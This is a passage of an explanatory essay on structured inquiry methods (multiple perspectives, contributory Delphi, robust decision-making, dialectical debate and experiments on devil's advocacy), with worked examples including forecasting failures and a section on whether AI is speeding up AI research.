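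The organisational perspective can explain choices that look irrational from the technical one. When Linstone analysed American defence needs in the 1960s, the technical priorities included better training, maintenance and communications equipment. The armed forces and their suppliers preferred new aircraft and ships. One reason was that officers did not reach high rank by running small programmes ("you don't get three stars running a $30,000 program").

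Mitroff and Linstone use Linstone's three perspectives within their fifth system, systems thinking, rather than within the multiple perspectives system. Linstone also places the set as a whole in systems thinking in *The Multiple Perspective Approach*. An inquirer who uses all three perspectives may need every other inquiry system, such as a formal model for the technical perspective and a debate for the organisational one. Linstone has also considered a fourth perspective, for religion and mythology, so there need not be exactly three.

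### Five nuclear power stations

Linstone describes a study of electricity forecasting at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency in the US Pacific Northwest. Until the late 1970s, all the region's utilities accepted that demand would grow by about 5 per cent a year. Over 25 years, that rate multiplies demand by $1.05^{25}$, or about 3.4, whereas 2 per cent a year multiplies it by only about 1.6. Partly because of such forecasts, the Washington Public Power Supply System set out to build five nuclear power stations. Demand grew much more slowly than expected. The System finished one of the five and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

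From the technical perspective, the forecasters had used sophisticated models but wrongly assumed that the economic boom of the 1960s and early 1970s would continue. The organisational perspective helps to explain why nobody challenged this assumption. The forecasting group consisted of economists, who preferred complex econometric models and did not question assumptions outside economics. From the personal perspective, three successive heads of the agency saw the coming shortage differently, first as a technical problem, then as a political one and then as a business one, and each looked for a different kind of solution.

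The case does not show that the region needed all three perspectives. An economist could have put 2 per cent into the same model and quickly seen the danger. Linstone cites William Ascher's 1978 review of forecasts of population, energy and the economy, which found that accuracy depended mainly on the core assumptions and much less on the sophistication of the model. That is a good reason to question assumptions, and talking to people outside the forecasting group is one way to do so. The Bonneville study was also done after the disaster, when it was already clear which assumption had failed. Linstone says that users of his approach "cannot expect scientific validation", so they must rely on case studies like this one, mostly by people who already favoured the method.

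Averaging several econometric forecasts would not have helped either if they all assumed that the boom would continue. Linstone's perspectives differ in what they treat as a relevant fact. Nobody can average a growth rate of 5 per cent with a lawyer's opinion that voters will refuse to pay for the power stations, even though that opinion might stop the project.

### A Delphi that seeks alternatives

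Mitroff and Turoff describe what they call a "Kantian" or "contributory" Delphi, which collects different views without trying to reconcile them. It is for problems too broad for any one speciality, so the organisers recruit people from several. A Delphi that aims at consensus, by contrast, works best with people who share a core of knowledge.

In the earlier example of electric lorries, an organiser who wants alternatives groups the answers by their reasoning instead of sending everyone the median date. One group of panellists expects the date to depend on battery prices, another expects it to depend on the electricity grid, and a third focuses on how haulage firms borrow money. In the next round, everyone adds to all three accounts and criticises them. The exercise produces several descriptions of how the change might happen, and the engineer's answer of 2060 becomes the forecast for a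 world where the grid delays the change.

By 1975 organisers had used this kind of Delphi to map the flow of materials through the steel industry and to forecast the future of leisure. Another, on the place of people with learning disabilities in society, needed psychiatrists, teachers and parents, because each group knew things that the others did not. In 1969 Kenneth Craver of the chemical company Monsanto ran one on the history of the internal combustion engine, to look for clues to events that might affect its future. Mitroff and Turoff compare the task to a jigsaw in which the players do not know whether the pieces belong to one puzzle or several. Turoff's Policy Delphi has the related aim of collecting the best arguments for and against each policy.

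A contributory Delphi avoids the pressure towards the median, but it lacks the natural stopping point of a consensus Delphi, which can end once the answers stop changing. Organisers can always ask for another alternative, and even a long list may not include the right one.

### Policies for many futures

People with several models of the future still have to choose what to do. The usual method is to give each future a probability and pick the policy with the best expected result. A field called decision-making under deep uncertainty tries to choose policies without these probabilities. Uncertainty is "deep" when analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are or how good each outcome would be.

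weeatquince (2020), in *How to think about an uncertain future*, a post by a pseudonymous member of the effective altruism movement, traces the field to work by RAND and the US military in the late 1980s. They had hoped that faster computers would let them predict the future. When this proved too hard, they used the computers to look for plans that would work without a prediction. One of their tools, assumption-based planning, consists of writing a plan down, finding the assumptions that it cannot do without, and asking what would happen if each were false. Another, exploratory modelling, means running a model under a wide range of assumptions to see which of them change the outcome. Analysts then look for a "robust" policy, one that does acceptably in most or all of the futures.

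Suppose an electricity company can build one large power station or add small units every two years. The large station produces cheaper power but takes ten years to build, and the company cannot cancel it without a heavy loss. The table gives the net benefit of each policy in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Demand grows fast | Demand grows slowly | Demand stays flat | Average | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
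| Large station | 700 | 250 | −500 | 150 | −500 |
| Small units | 250 | 150 | 20 | 140 | 20 |

The large station has the better average result, but it loses half a billion dollars if demand stays flat. The small units never lose money, so they are the more robust choice. Linstone reports that a real company, Southern California Edison, reasoned this way. By 1988, it considered only additions that it could complete within two years.

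The average is also sensitive to small changes in probability. If the probability of flat demand rises from 33 to 35 per cent, and the other two futures share the rest equally, the small units have the higher expected benefit. Few forecasters could justify choosing 33 per cent over 35. Even if equal probabilities are a fair way to represent ignorance, the result depends on how the analyst divides up the futures. If she lists flat demand twice, once for a recession and once for better insulation, there are four futures, and the large station's average falls to −12.5 and that of the small units to 110.

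Robustness has its own problems, because people define it in different ways and the definitions can lead to different choices. One common measure is regret, the difference between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best policy would have achieved there. In the table, the largest possible regret is 520 for the large station and 450 for the small units, so the small units also do better on this measure. But if the large station earned 800 in the first column instead of 700, the largest regret for the small units would be 550. The company would then minimise its largest regret by building the large station, although the small units would still have the better worst result.

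Ignoring probabilities can also be expensive. If the company had good evidence that the chance of flat demand was only 1 per cent, and the other two futures were equally likely, choosing the small units would cost it about $267 million in expected benefit. Nor can analysts avoid probabilities altogether. When they leave out a future in which everyone stops using electricity next year because they consider it too unlikely, they are making a rough judgement of probability.

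A company can often do better than either policy by preparing to adapt. It could start with small units and order the large station once demand has passed an agreed level. This works only if the warning comes early enough, and it also depends on the list of futures. Analysts may generate thousands of futures by changing the numbers in a single simulation, but whatever the simulation omits will be missing from all of them. A large exercise of this kind can therefore still be closer to analytic modelling than to multiple perspectives.

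### Cremer and Kemp on existential risk

weeatquince thinks that effective altruists who worry about the distant future rely too much on expected value. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make a broader complaint about research on existential risk, which covers human extinction and other permanent disasters. They argue that the field depends on one narrow set of values and one narrow set of methods, which they call the "techno-utopian approach".

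The values have three parts. Transhumanism holds that it is valuable for people to become something more than human. Total utilitarianism seeks the largest possible sum of well-being, so it counts extra happy people as a gain. Strong longtermism gives priority, at least in some situations, to effects on the very distant future. Together they lead to a definition of existential catastrophe as the loss of future value. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's original version, humanity suffers such a catastrophe if nuclear war kills everyone, and also if people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would not put those two outcomes in the same category. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism.

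They also criticise the way the field uses expected value. Bostrom considers a 1 per cent chance that the future could contain $10^{54}$ people. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or $10^{-20}$, would then be worth

$$0.01\times 10^{54}\times 10^{-20} = 10^{32}\text{ lives},$$

which is vastly more than the number of people alive today. Cremer and Kemp also mention a low estimate of $10^{16}$ future people, for a humanity that never leaves Earth. With that figure, the same calculation gives a millionth of one life. The answer depends almost entirely on a guess about space settlement, which is a good reason to want a second model.

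Cremer and Kemp say that researchers tend to list hazards and ask whether each could kill everyone. Specialists in climate and natural disasters also study how exposed and vulnerable people are, and how their responses might make things worse. A moderate volcanic eruption in the wrong place could do enormous damage by cutting off infrastructure that many countries depend on, but a list of hazards big enough to cause extinction would leave it out. Cremer and Kemp want to separate the scientific study of catastrophes from the ethics of which futures are good, use more varied methods, and have the public deliberate about which risks to accept.

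Defenders of the field can reply that concern about extinction does not require any of the three values. A 1 per cent chance of killing the 8 billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral views condemn extinction. Their criticism is therefore stronger where researchers count stagnation as a catastrophe, or ask people today to make large sacrifices for a much bigger future population. Unpopular values can also be correct, as those of the early opponents of slavery were. Cremer and Kemp agree that popularity does not determine which values are correct, but they think it is dangerous to rely on one unusual view when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

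Another reply is that newer definitions are neutral. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as a threat to "humanity's long-term potential" and leaves people to work out what that potential is once they are safe. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can list the threats to something before deciding what it is. Their objection is fair for unusual futures, such as a stable world without industry, but it matters less for extinction, which would end nearly every kind of potential.

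Their preference for hazards with more data is harder to defend. They complain that researchers rank AI above climate change, even though the evidence about AI is speculative and there is much more evidence about climate change. But a hazard that has never occurred will always have less data, so a rule that favours well-documented dangers would rank every new hazard too low.

Cremer and Kemp also object that the field treats dangerous technology as unstoppable and seldom studies how to stop it. They point to the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have discouraged further research. AI is a harder case because companies and governments expect much more from it than armies ever gained from weather modification. Still, Cremer and Kemp were right that the option of stopping deserved study, and many AI researchers have since come to favour it.

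### Cost, combination and weak views

Every additional perspective costs money, because it needs its own data and people who know how to collect them. Mitroff and Turoff add that several models may overwhelm people used to a single best one.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody has a rule for combining the perspectives. Linstone says that there is no correct set of perspectives and no formula for weighting them. He compares the decision-maker to a jury, which hears the witnesses and both lawyers and then has to make up its own mind. But in court the judge excludes some evidence, the law sets a standard of proof, and in most serious cases the jurors have to agree. Linstone's method has no such rules, so an executive who has heard three perspectives can follow the one that supports what he already wanted to do. Linstone suggests showing him the separate perspectives, perhaps with a tentative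 combination of them, and accepts that he may be unable to explain his choice even afterwards. If he can't, other people cannot check his reasoning the way they could check a model.

Without a rule, people may also give every perspective the same weight. Linstone mentions a survey in which people thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes, when strokes killed 85 per cent more. A health service that gave equal weight to the public's estimate and the death certificates would spend its money badly.

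The organisational perspective can also mislead by making people's motives look like evidence about the facts. In the American argument over oil reserves, conservationists preferred low estimates, while the industry preferred high ones when prices were high and low ones when prices were low. Linstone concludes that more accurate forecasts would hardly matter, because each side uses them to defend a policy it has already chosen. But some estimates were much better than others, and asking who benefited from an estimate could not show how accurate it was. In 1908 the US Geological Survey put the country's total oil at between 10 and 24.5 billion barrels and expected it to run out between 1935 and 1943. The United States has since produced more than 200 billion barrels.

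A perspective deserves weight on the questions that its evidence can answer. Residents who fear a planned nuclear power station are a good source on whether the town will allow it, but a poor source on how many deaths it is likely to cause.

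## Dialectical debate

Dialectical debate needs only two views of a problem, but they must be directly opposed. Supporters of a plan and a counterplan interpret the same data and argue until each side's assumptions are clear. A decision-maker who has watched the debate then forms a new view. The guarantor is the conflict, which should expose what experts overlook when they agree.

Suppose the town with the underused bus route has to decide what to do about it. Buses run once an hour and carry six passengers on average. One councillor wants three buses an hour, arguing that few people will plan their day around an hourly bus. Another wants to close the route, arguing from the low passenger numbers that hardly anyone needs to make the journey. They accept the same figure but disagree about whether more people would travel if the buses ran more often. Once they have stated this disagreement,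 the council can investigate that question.

### Courtrooms, devil's advocates and lists

In a courtroom, each side picks its own evidence. The councillor who wants more buses would bring a survey in which residents promise to use them, and her opponent would bring the accounts. In Linstone and Turoff's book, Mitroff and Turoff object that this mixes up arguments and data. Their method keeps the two strictly separate, so the audience can see how much each conclusion depends on an assumption. They admit that this makes the debate artificial. They don't mention another drawback, which is that people arguing over a fixed set of figures lack the incentive to look for new facts that lawyers have when they want to win.

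Devil's advocacy means attacking a plan without offering another. The name comes from a Catholic official who argued against making a candidate a saint and did not have to suggest a better one. On the council, a devil's advocate might only point out that drivers are scarce and that costs could triple. Mason (1969), in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, says a good planning technique should expose the assumptions behind a plan and suggest new, more relevant ones. A devil's advocate can do the first but has no duty to do the second, so the council may end up with no plan. But devil's advocacy takes few resources, and one sceptical person can do it when nobody has a counterplan.

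When a report only lists different views, the people who hold them don't have to answer each other. A report with one page each from passengers, drivers and taxpayers may contain every important argument. But the drivers can write about working hours and the taxpayers about subsidies without either group finding out that the other rejects one of its assumptions.

### Mason's company

Mason tried the method at RMK Abrasives, whose executives had split into two camps over the company's future. According to Mitroff and Turoff, the company's survival depended on the decision, and both camps had left many of the assumptions behind their plans unstated.

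Mason studied the company and interviewed both camps at length. He then brought them together and listed their assumptions on two halves of a display board, with each assumption facing its contrary. Neither camp had ever fully worked out its own position, and they had known that they disagreed but not precisely how or why.

Next, he took typical figures about the company, such as its profit and its rate of return on investment, and showed that each could support either plan. If the return were 6 per cent, for example, a camp that wanted to expand could say that the company earned so little because it was too small to buy materials cheaply, while a camp that wanted to cut back could say that it already made too many products. Mason showed the executives, who had thought they were arguing about the figures, that they disagreed about the assumptions they used to interpret them.

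Finally, he asked the executives to write a new plan that incorporated both of the old ones. They did, and both camps felt they had examined their course of action better than usual.

In his draft chapter on Hegel, Churchman had already defended the seemingly presumptuous idea of having an outsider tell executives what they believe. He rejected the view that people are always the best authority on their own minds, and thought that one person may be far more sensitive to another's reactions than that other person is. He suggested that when two parties fight over resources, each should state what the other wants as well as its own wants. The executives could at least correct the board if Mason had misunderstood them.

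However, the case is weak evidence because Mason chose both the pairs of assumptions and the figures. Pairing every assumption with an exact contrary makes the dispute look tidier than most real ones, in which one side often cares about something the other has never considered. The executives' satisfaction is also little evidence that the new plan was good, which would need to be tested in controlled experiments.

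### Rating the assumptions

Mason and Mitroff later turned this into a procedure that others could follow. *Assumptional Analysis* (1979) describes its parts as uncovering the assumptions behind a policy, analysing their effects and challenging them. Mitroff and Emshoff's *On Strategic Assumption-Making* (1979) presents it as a method for messy organisational problems, and Mason and Mitroff's *Challenging Strategic Planning Assumptions* (1981) covers it at book length.

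The organisers first group participants who think alike, so that the groups differ from one another as much as possible. Each group takes one strategy and lists everyone who could affect it or be affected by it. The group then works backwards from the strategy to the assumptions about each of these people that would have to be true for it to succeed. It drops any assumption whose opposite would leave the strategy unchanged, and rates the rest by how important they are to the strategy and how certain they are to be true.

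An early user was a drug company whose managers disagreed over whether to raise, lower or hold the price of a major product threatened by cheaper copies. The table uses invented ratings, out of ten, to show how the group that favoured a higher price might have rated some of its assumptions.

| Assumption | Importance | Certainty | What the group does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors pay little attention to a drug's price | 9 | 4 | Debates it first |
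| The factory can keep up its present output | 9 | 9 | Relies on it, but watches for trouble |
| Newspapers will not write about the price | 3 | 3 | Comes back to it if there is time |
| Wholesalers will go on ordering monthly | 2 | 9 | Ignores it |

The groups then meet. Each presents its assumptions while the others ask only for clarification. Afterwards, they debate the assumptions that are both important and uncertain. They try to agree on a revised set of assumptions and build a strategy on it. If they fail, they still have a list of their disagreements and can decide which to investigate. For example, the drug company could ask a few hundred doctors what its product costs and see how many know.

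The ratings help people decide how to use limited time, but they can direct attention to the wrong assumption. Suppose one assumption is 90 per cent certain and its failure would cost £50 million, while another is 50 per cent certain and its failure would cost £6 million. The expected losses are £5 million and £3 million, so the more certain assumption deserves more attention. A worse problem is that people rate their own certainty. The electricity forecasters in the Pacific Northwest would surely have rated 5 per cent annual growth as both important and certain, and moved on. The procedure would have exposed the mistake only if another group had given the assumption a low score for certainty.

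### Opposites that nobody should believe

Mitroff and Turoff assume that people can find or construct a plan and a counterplan on every important issue. The ease of constructing a counterplan is part of the problem. In a 1969 memo, the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". Tobacco companies could always find somebody to dispute that smoking causes lung cancer, and a person who watched two well-matched speakers debate it would have thought the evidence was much more evenly balanced than it was. Mitroff and Turoff would not use debate for clear-cut problems, but organisers who assume every important question has two serious sides will sometimes make a clear-cut problem look like a wicked one.

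When an issue has more than two sides, as the drug company's did, the choice of opponents matters. A debate exposes the assumptions on which the two sides differ, but not the ones they share. Both councillors, for example, may assume that people want to travel to the town centre, where the bus goes. If most residents need to get to the hospital instead, the councillors could argue about the bus's frequency without finding this out. Agreement can therefore hide a mistake in dialectical debate too. A third side would help only if it rejected the shared assumption.

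### One figure, two conclusions

The method also requires the same data to fit both sides. Mitroff's *A Communication Model of Dialectical Inquiring Systems* (1971) goes further, using probability theory to argue against a sharp distinction between fact and theory. A simple calculation with Bayes' rule shows what is right about this argument.

Let $H$ be the claim that the route would fill up if buses ran more often, $K$ the claim that hardly anyone wants to make the journey, and $E$ the figure of six passengers. Treating $H$ and $K$ as the only possibilities,

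$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(K\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid K)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(K)}.$$

The councillor who wants more buses thinks that an hourly bus would be almost empty if nobody needed it, so she finds six passengers encouraging. She sets $P(E\mid H)=0.6$ and $P(E\mid K)=0.3$. Her opponent thinks that even a bad service would attract more than six people if there were real demand, so he reverses the two numbers. If both start at 50 per cent for $H$, she moves up to 67 per cent and he moves down to 33. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. They draw opposite conclusions from the same figure because they disagree about how many people put up with an inconvenient bus.

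No single person, however, can count the figure as evidence for both claims, because the probabilities of the two claims must add up to one. A third councillor who gives equal weight to each colleague's assumptions gets 0.45 for both $P(E\mid H)$ and $P(E\mid K)$. She stays at 50 per cent because the figure, though consistent with both claims, doesn't favour either under her assumptions.

Other data would be much harder to read both ways. If the town ran three buses an hour for six months and they stayed empty, the councillor who wanted more buses could blame the weather and the timetable, but each excuse would make her position less probable, since both would have to be true. Mitroff and Turoff postulate only that some set of data fits both sides, not that all data will. Organisers therefore have an unfortunate incentive to choose figures that fit both plans. This produces a well-balanced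 debate, but it may leave out the one figure that could have settled it.

### Synthesis and compromise

The management writer Mary Parker Follett described wanting a library window shut when another reader wanted it open. They opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting, so the other reader got fresh air and Follett avoided the draught. Leaving the first window half open would have been a compromise, and might have annoyed both of them.

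Dialectical debate aims for the kind of solution found by the two readers in Follett's example. Mitroff and Turoff do not promise that a debate will produce one, but they expect a new agreement reached this way to be stronger than one reached by the other methods. Follett's solution was possible because the readers wanted different things and could both have them once they had explained their reasons. Disagreements about facts are different. If one forecaster expects 20 passengers on a bus and another expects 60, the midpoint of 40 is more accurate than both forecasts only when the true number lies between 30 and 50.

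Both sides in a factual dispute can be partly right. In 1920, in Washington, the astronomers Harlow Shapley and Heber Curtis debated the size of the universe. Curtis was right that the spiral nebulae are separate galaxies, and Shapley was right that the Sun is far from the centre of our own. Shapley thought our galaxy was about 300,000 light years across and Curtis about 30,000, while the usual modern figure is about 100,000. Nobody could have worked this out from the debate itself. A debate can show people which measurement they need, but somebody still has to take it. Edwin Hubble settled the main question a few years later by using stars of known brightness to measure the distance to the Andromeda nebula, which he found lay far outside our galaxy.

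### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A current dispute about AI is structured much like Mason's case. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argued that AI would change the world gradually, like electricity. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations change slowly and will set the pace of its effects.

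In October 2026, Google DeepMind published figures that both camps can use. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the AI model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but found that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. Decrypt gave more detail in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (October 2026). The table shows how each camp could read the figures, given its general position.

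| Google DeepMind's figure | Reading if AI is on course to automate AI research | Reading if people and institutions set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote most of the production code | AI has taken over a large part of the job within a few years | Writing code was never what held research back |
| About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute | About 12% already needed nobody, and that share will grow | People are still needed even in coding, where AI is strongest |
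| An internal index of AI capability rose at a steady rate | AI made up for research getting harder | AI made little difference |
| Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and organisational investment | More computing power can also run more AI researchers | Money and management still decide how fast a laboratory moves |

A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows why AI could write most of the code without much effect on the pace of research. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

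$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

Suppose that coding takes up 30 per cent of the time needed for an advance in AI. If AI doubles the speed of coding, research becomes only 18 per cent faster, a change that an index's normal fluctuations could easily hide. Even instant coding would make research only 43 per cent faster. But if AI made 95 per cent of the work 20 times faster, research would go about ten times as fast. Both those who expect AI to take over the other tasks and those who expect it to get stuck on them should therefore predict a small effect at this stage, so the finding gives little reason to favour either view.

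It does count somewhat against *AI 2027* in particular, where AI assistants were already making the leading company's progress on algorithms 50 per cent faster in early 2026. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so the overall gain would have been smaller, but it should probably have been visible by October.

The camps make different assumptions about whether AI will learn to do the rest of the research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, distinguishes research engineers' work, such as writing code and fixing bugs, from research scientists' work, such as choosing hypotheses and deciding which experiments to give computing power. AI was helping most with the engineering. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its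 performance on open-ended ones, which would make the scientists' work much harder to automate. The other camp can reply that AI has kept taking on tasks that used to need a person.

The camps can also disagree about what would have happened without AI. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). This seems to contradict the October finding, but both could be true if progress would have slowed down without AI because the easy improvements were running out. In that case, AI contributed a lot even though the index stayed steady. If progress would have stayed steady without AI, Kavukcuoglu was exaggerating.

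The two sides also disagree about how quickly better AI changes the world outside the laboratory. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* camp argues against the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict "speed limits" on AI progress. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports a study of more than 700 software firms, which found that coding agents greatly increased the amount of code but not the amount of software the firms released. Kapoor and his co-authors could cite this as an example of organisations failing to keep up. Their opponents could say that firms have had little time to adjust, and that AI will soon check code as well as write it.

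Laying out the assumptions this way also shows that the two positions are not true opposites. AI research could speed up enormously inside a few companies while hospitals, courts and schools took decades to change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously, and mainly doubt that it must lead to superintelligence. The two positions come closest to contradicting each other on the spread of advanced AI once it exists.

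Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier. They warned that new data might not resolve this disagreement, because the two groups make different assumptions about how AI research works. Some evidence would still be hard to interpret as supporting both views. A company could give two similar teams the same computing power for six months and let only one of them use AI, to test directly what AI contributes. It could also report how often AI systems choose the experiments. If they chose nearly all of them and progress stayed at its old rate with no sign of research getting harder, it would be hard to keep expecting an explosion in AI progress.

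Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to find a "middle ground" with *AI 2027*, and hard to understand one worldview when committed to a different one. The two camps have nevertheless written a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. Kokotajlo and his co-authors still expected progress to accelerate rapidly around the time that AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor still expected gradual change. The two camps agreed mostly on policy. According to a summary of the joint essay, both want to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, make developers more open, have independent auditors check them, and prevent AI from improving itself without anyone monitoring it.

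This is closer to Follett's window than to a half-open one, since neither camp had to move its forecast towards the other's. It also gives both camps a reason to want better data. Toner and colleagues point out that outsiders depend almost entirely on what AI companies choose to publish about the automation of their research. As in Mason's company, both sides in the debate over the October finding are interpreting figures that somebody else picked, in this case Google, which has a commercial interest in how people read them.

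## Experiments on structured disagreement

The executives at RMK Abrasives liked the debate that Mason ran, but nobody could tell whether it had improved their plan. Since the 1970s, management researchers have tested whether debate helps by giving many people the same problem, varying how much disagreement they hear, and scoring their answers. Debate is probably the most directly tested of the five systems.

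In the usual design, all participants read about a company with a decision to make. Suppose it makes garden tools and could open its own shops. Some participants get only an expert's report, which recommends opening them. Others also get a devil's advocate's critique of the report's assumptions, for example that gardeners care about brands. The rest get the report and a full counterplan, which starts from opposite assumptions and recommends selling online. Researchers call this last treatment "dialectical inquiry". Experiments on groups often add a condition in which the members discuss the case until they agree, without a critique or counterplan.

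Much of the research has compared devil's advocacy, which critiques a plan, with dialectical debate, which sets a counterplan against it. Richard Cosier, a management researcher, pointed out that a devil's advocate might provide the whole benefit of examining assumptions without a second plan. If he is right, the counterplan, the most distinctive part of dialectical debate, is unnecessary.

### Predicting a number

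Many of the early experiments used prediction tasks, because experimenters can mark a prediction exactly. A participant sees a few figures about a company, predicts another figure such as next year's profit, learns the right answer and moves on to the next company. The experimenter produces the answers from a formula, such as

$$y = w x_1 + (1-w)x_2 + e,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ might be scores for the company's products and its sales staff, and $e$ is random noise. The participant has to work out the weight $w$. The expert's report recommends one weight, and the counterplan recommends another.

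In *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods*, Schwenk and Cosier (1980) compared how well people made predictions under each method. A calm, objective devil's advocate helped people more than a carping one. In another experiment, with three contexts, Cosier found no significant overall difference between the critique and the counterplan, although the context seemed to matter when people had a counterplan.

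An example suggests why. Suppose the expert recommends $w = 0.8$ and the counterplan recommends $w = 0.2$. People who read only the expert's report use 0.8, and people who also read the counterplan settle on 0.5.

| True weight | Error with the report alone | Error with the report and counterplan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (the expert is right) | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 (the truth is halfway) | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 (the counterplan is right) | 0.6 | 0.3 |

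If each case comes up equally often, the counterplan cuts the average error from 0.3 to 0.2. But if the expert is right three times out of four and the counterplan is right the fourth time, the report alone has an average error of 0.15 and the counterplan doubles it to 0.3. The experimenter decides how often the expert is wrong, and this choice strongly affects which method has the smaller error. A real company would have to guess how often its experts are wrong.

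Mitroff and Mason had a different objection to these experiments. They had never recommended debate for well-structured tasks like these, which had a fixed formula behind them. Schweiger and Finger (1984) also doubted that the experiments had set up the two methods properly. They found signs that the order of presentation affected the results, so someone who reads the counterplan last may favour it only because it is fresh in their mind.

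The medium of presentation might also affect the results. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (Schwenk, 1984) gave people a company case instead of a prediction task and asked them for alternative strategies and a recommendation. Some read the expert's report, critique or counterplan, others watched it on videotape, and a control group got none of them. A confident speaker on video may persuade people with words they would have ignored on paper, so an experiment that uses only one medium cannot separate the effect of the method from that of its delivery.

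### Groups that argued and groups that agreed

Companies mostly make strategy in groups, so prediction tasks for individuals leave out an important part of the process. In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of business students work on a case using a counterplan, a devil's advocate or ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Groups that used a counterplan or a devil's advocate produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups did. The counterplan also brought out better assumptions than the devil's advocate, which is the best experimental evidence that a counterplan is worth writing.

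However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to work together again and more ready to accept their group's decision. A manager who needs six department heads to carry out a plan might reasonably choose a slightly worse plan that they all support.

The students had no careers at stake and met only briefly. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, therefore ran a longer study with fast-rising middle managers involved in strategic planning. Again, the groups that argued made better decisions than the consensus groups, and practice helped.

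Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, looked for the reason by comparing each group's work with the average of its members' individual work. The groups that used a counterplan or a devil's advocate did significantly better than their average member, but the consensus groups did not. Suppose four managers would score 4, 5, 6 and 9 on their own, an average of 6. If their group also scores 6, it has wasted the best manager's knowledge, and the company could have expected the same result from picking one of the four at random.

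People do not always dislike arguing. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments with a business game, one on final-year undergraduates and the other on experienced managers. Compared with a devil's advocate or consensus, the counterplan gave companies in the game a better long-term position and left participants more satisfied. The game may explain their satisfaction, since players expect a contest.

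### Why the reviewers disagreed

By the mid-1980s, some evidence supported devil's advocacy and some supported debate. Cosier and his colleagues had run controlled experiments, mostly on individuals, which tended to favour the devil's advocate. Mitroff and his colleagues had worked with real organisations on messy problems, without control groups, and reported that debate helped. Each side thought the other's evidence was close to worthless. They disagreed about what counts as knowledge, as the builders of the World Model and their critics had, and no further experiment based on a formula would have satisfied Mitroff.

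Small samples made things worse. Suppose that 120 people form 30 groups of four and that each of three methods gets 10 groups. If the groups' scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between the average scores of two methods has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{10}} \approx 0.45\,\sigma.$$

Only a difference of about $0.9\sigma$ or more would then be statistically significant. If a counterplan were really better than a critique by $0.2\sigma$, the researchers would need nearly 400 groups for each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Most small experiments will fail to detect a difference of this size, and sometimes the worse method will look better by chance.

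Schwenk (1989), in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, pooled the results of many studies to try to resolve the dispute, and published another meta-analysis in 1990. As De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise the later one, people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. The case for the counterplan was less clear. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, read the literature as showing that both methods improve on an expert's report, then compared face-to-face groups with groups that communicated by computer.

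It is therefore fairly safe to say that a group should have somebody criticise the expert's report. It is still unclear whether the group should also have somebody prepare a counterplan. Pooling the experiments' results cannot answer that question if, as Schweiger and Finger suspected, different experimenters gave the same name to different treatments.

### Dissent that people believe in

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested whether a devil's advocate, who everyone knows is playing a part, is as effective as a member who really disagrees. They put 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option from the start, while in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. People who have made a choice tend to look for information that supports it, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than the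 devil's advocate did. Confidence seems to be part of the explanation, since a group with no real dissenter has little reason to doubt itself.

Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2001 when they compared a person who sincerely held a minority view with people whom the experimenters had assigned to argue for it. The sincere dissenter prompted the others to come up with more and better solutions. In related work, Nemeth's group found that people who heard a devil's advocate often thought up new arguments for what they already believed. A manager who appoints a devil's advocate may therefore become more certain of the original plan because it seems to have passed a test.

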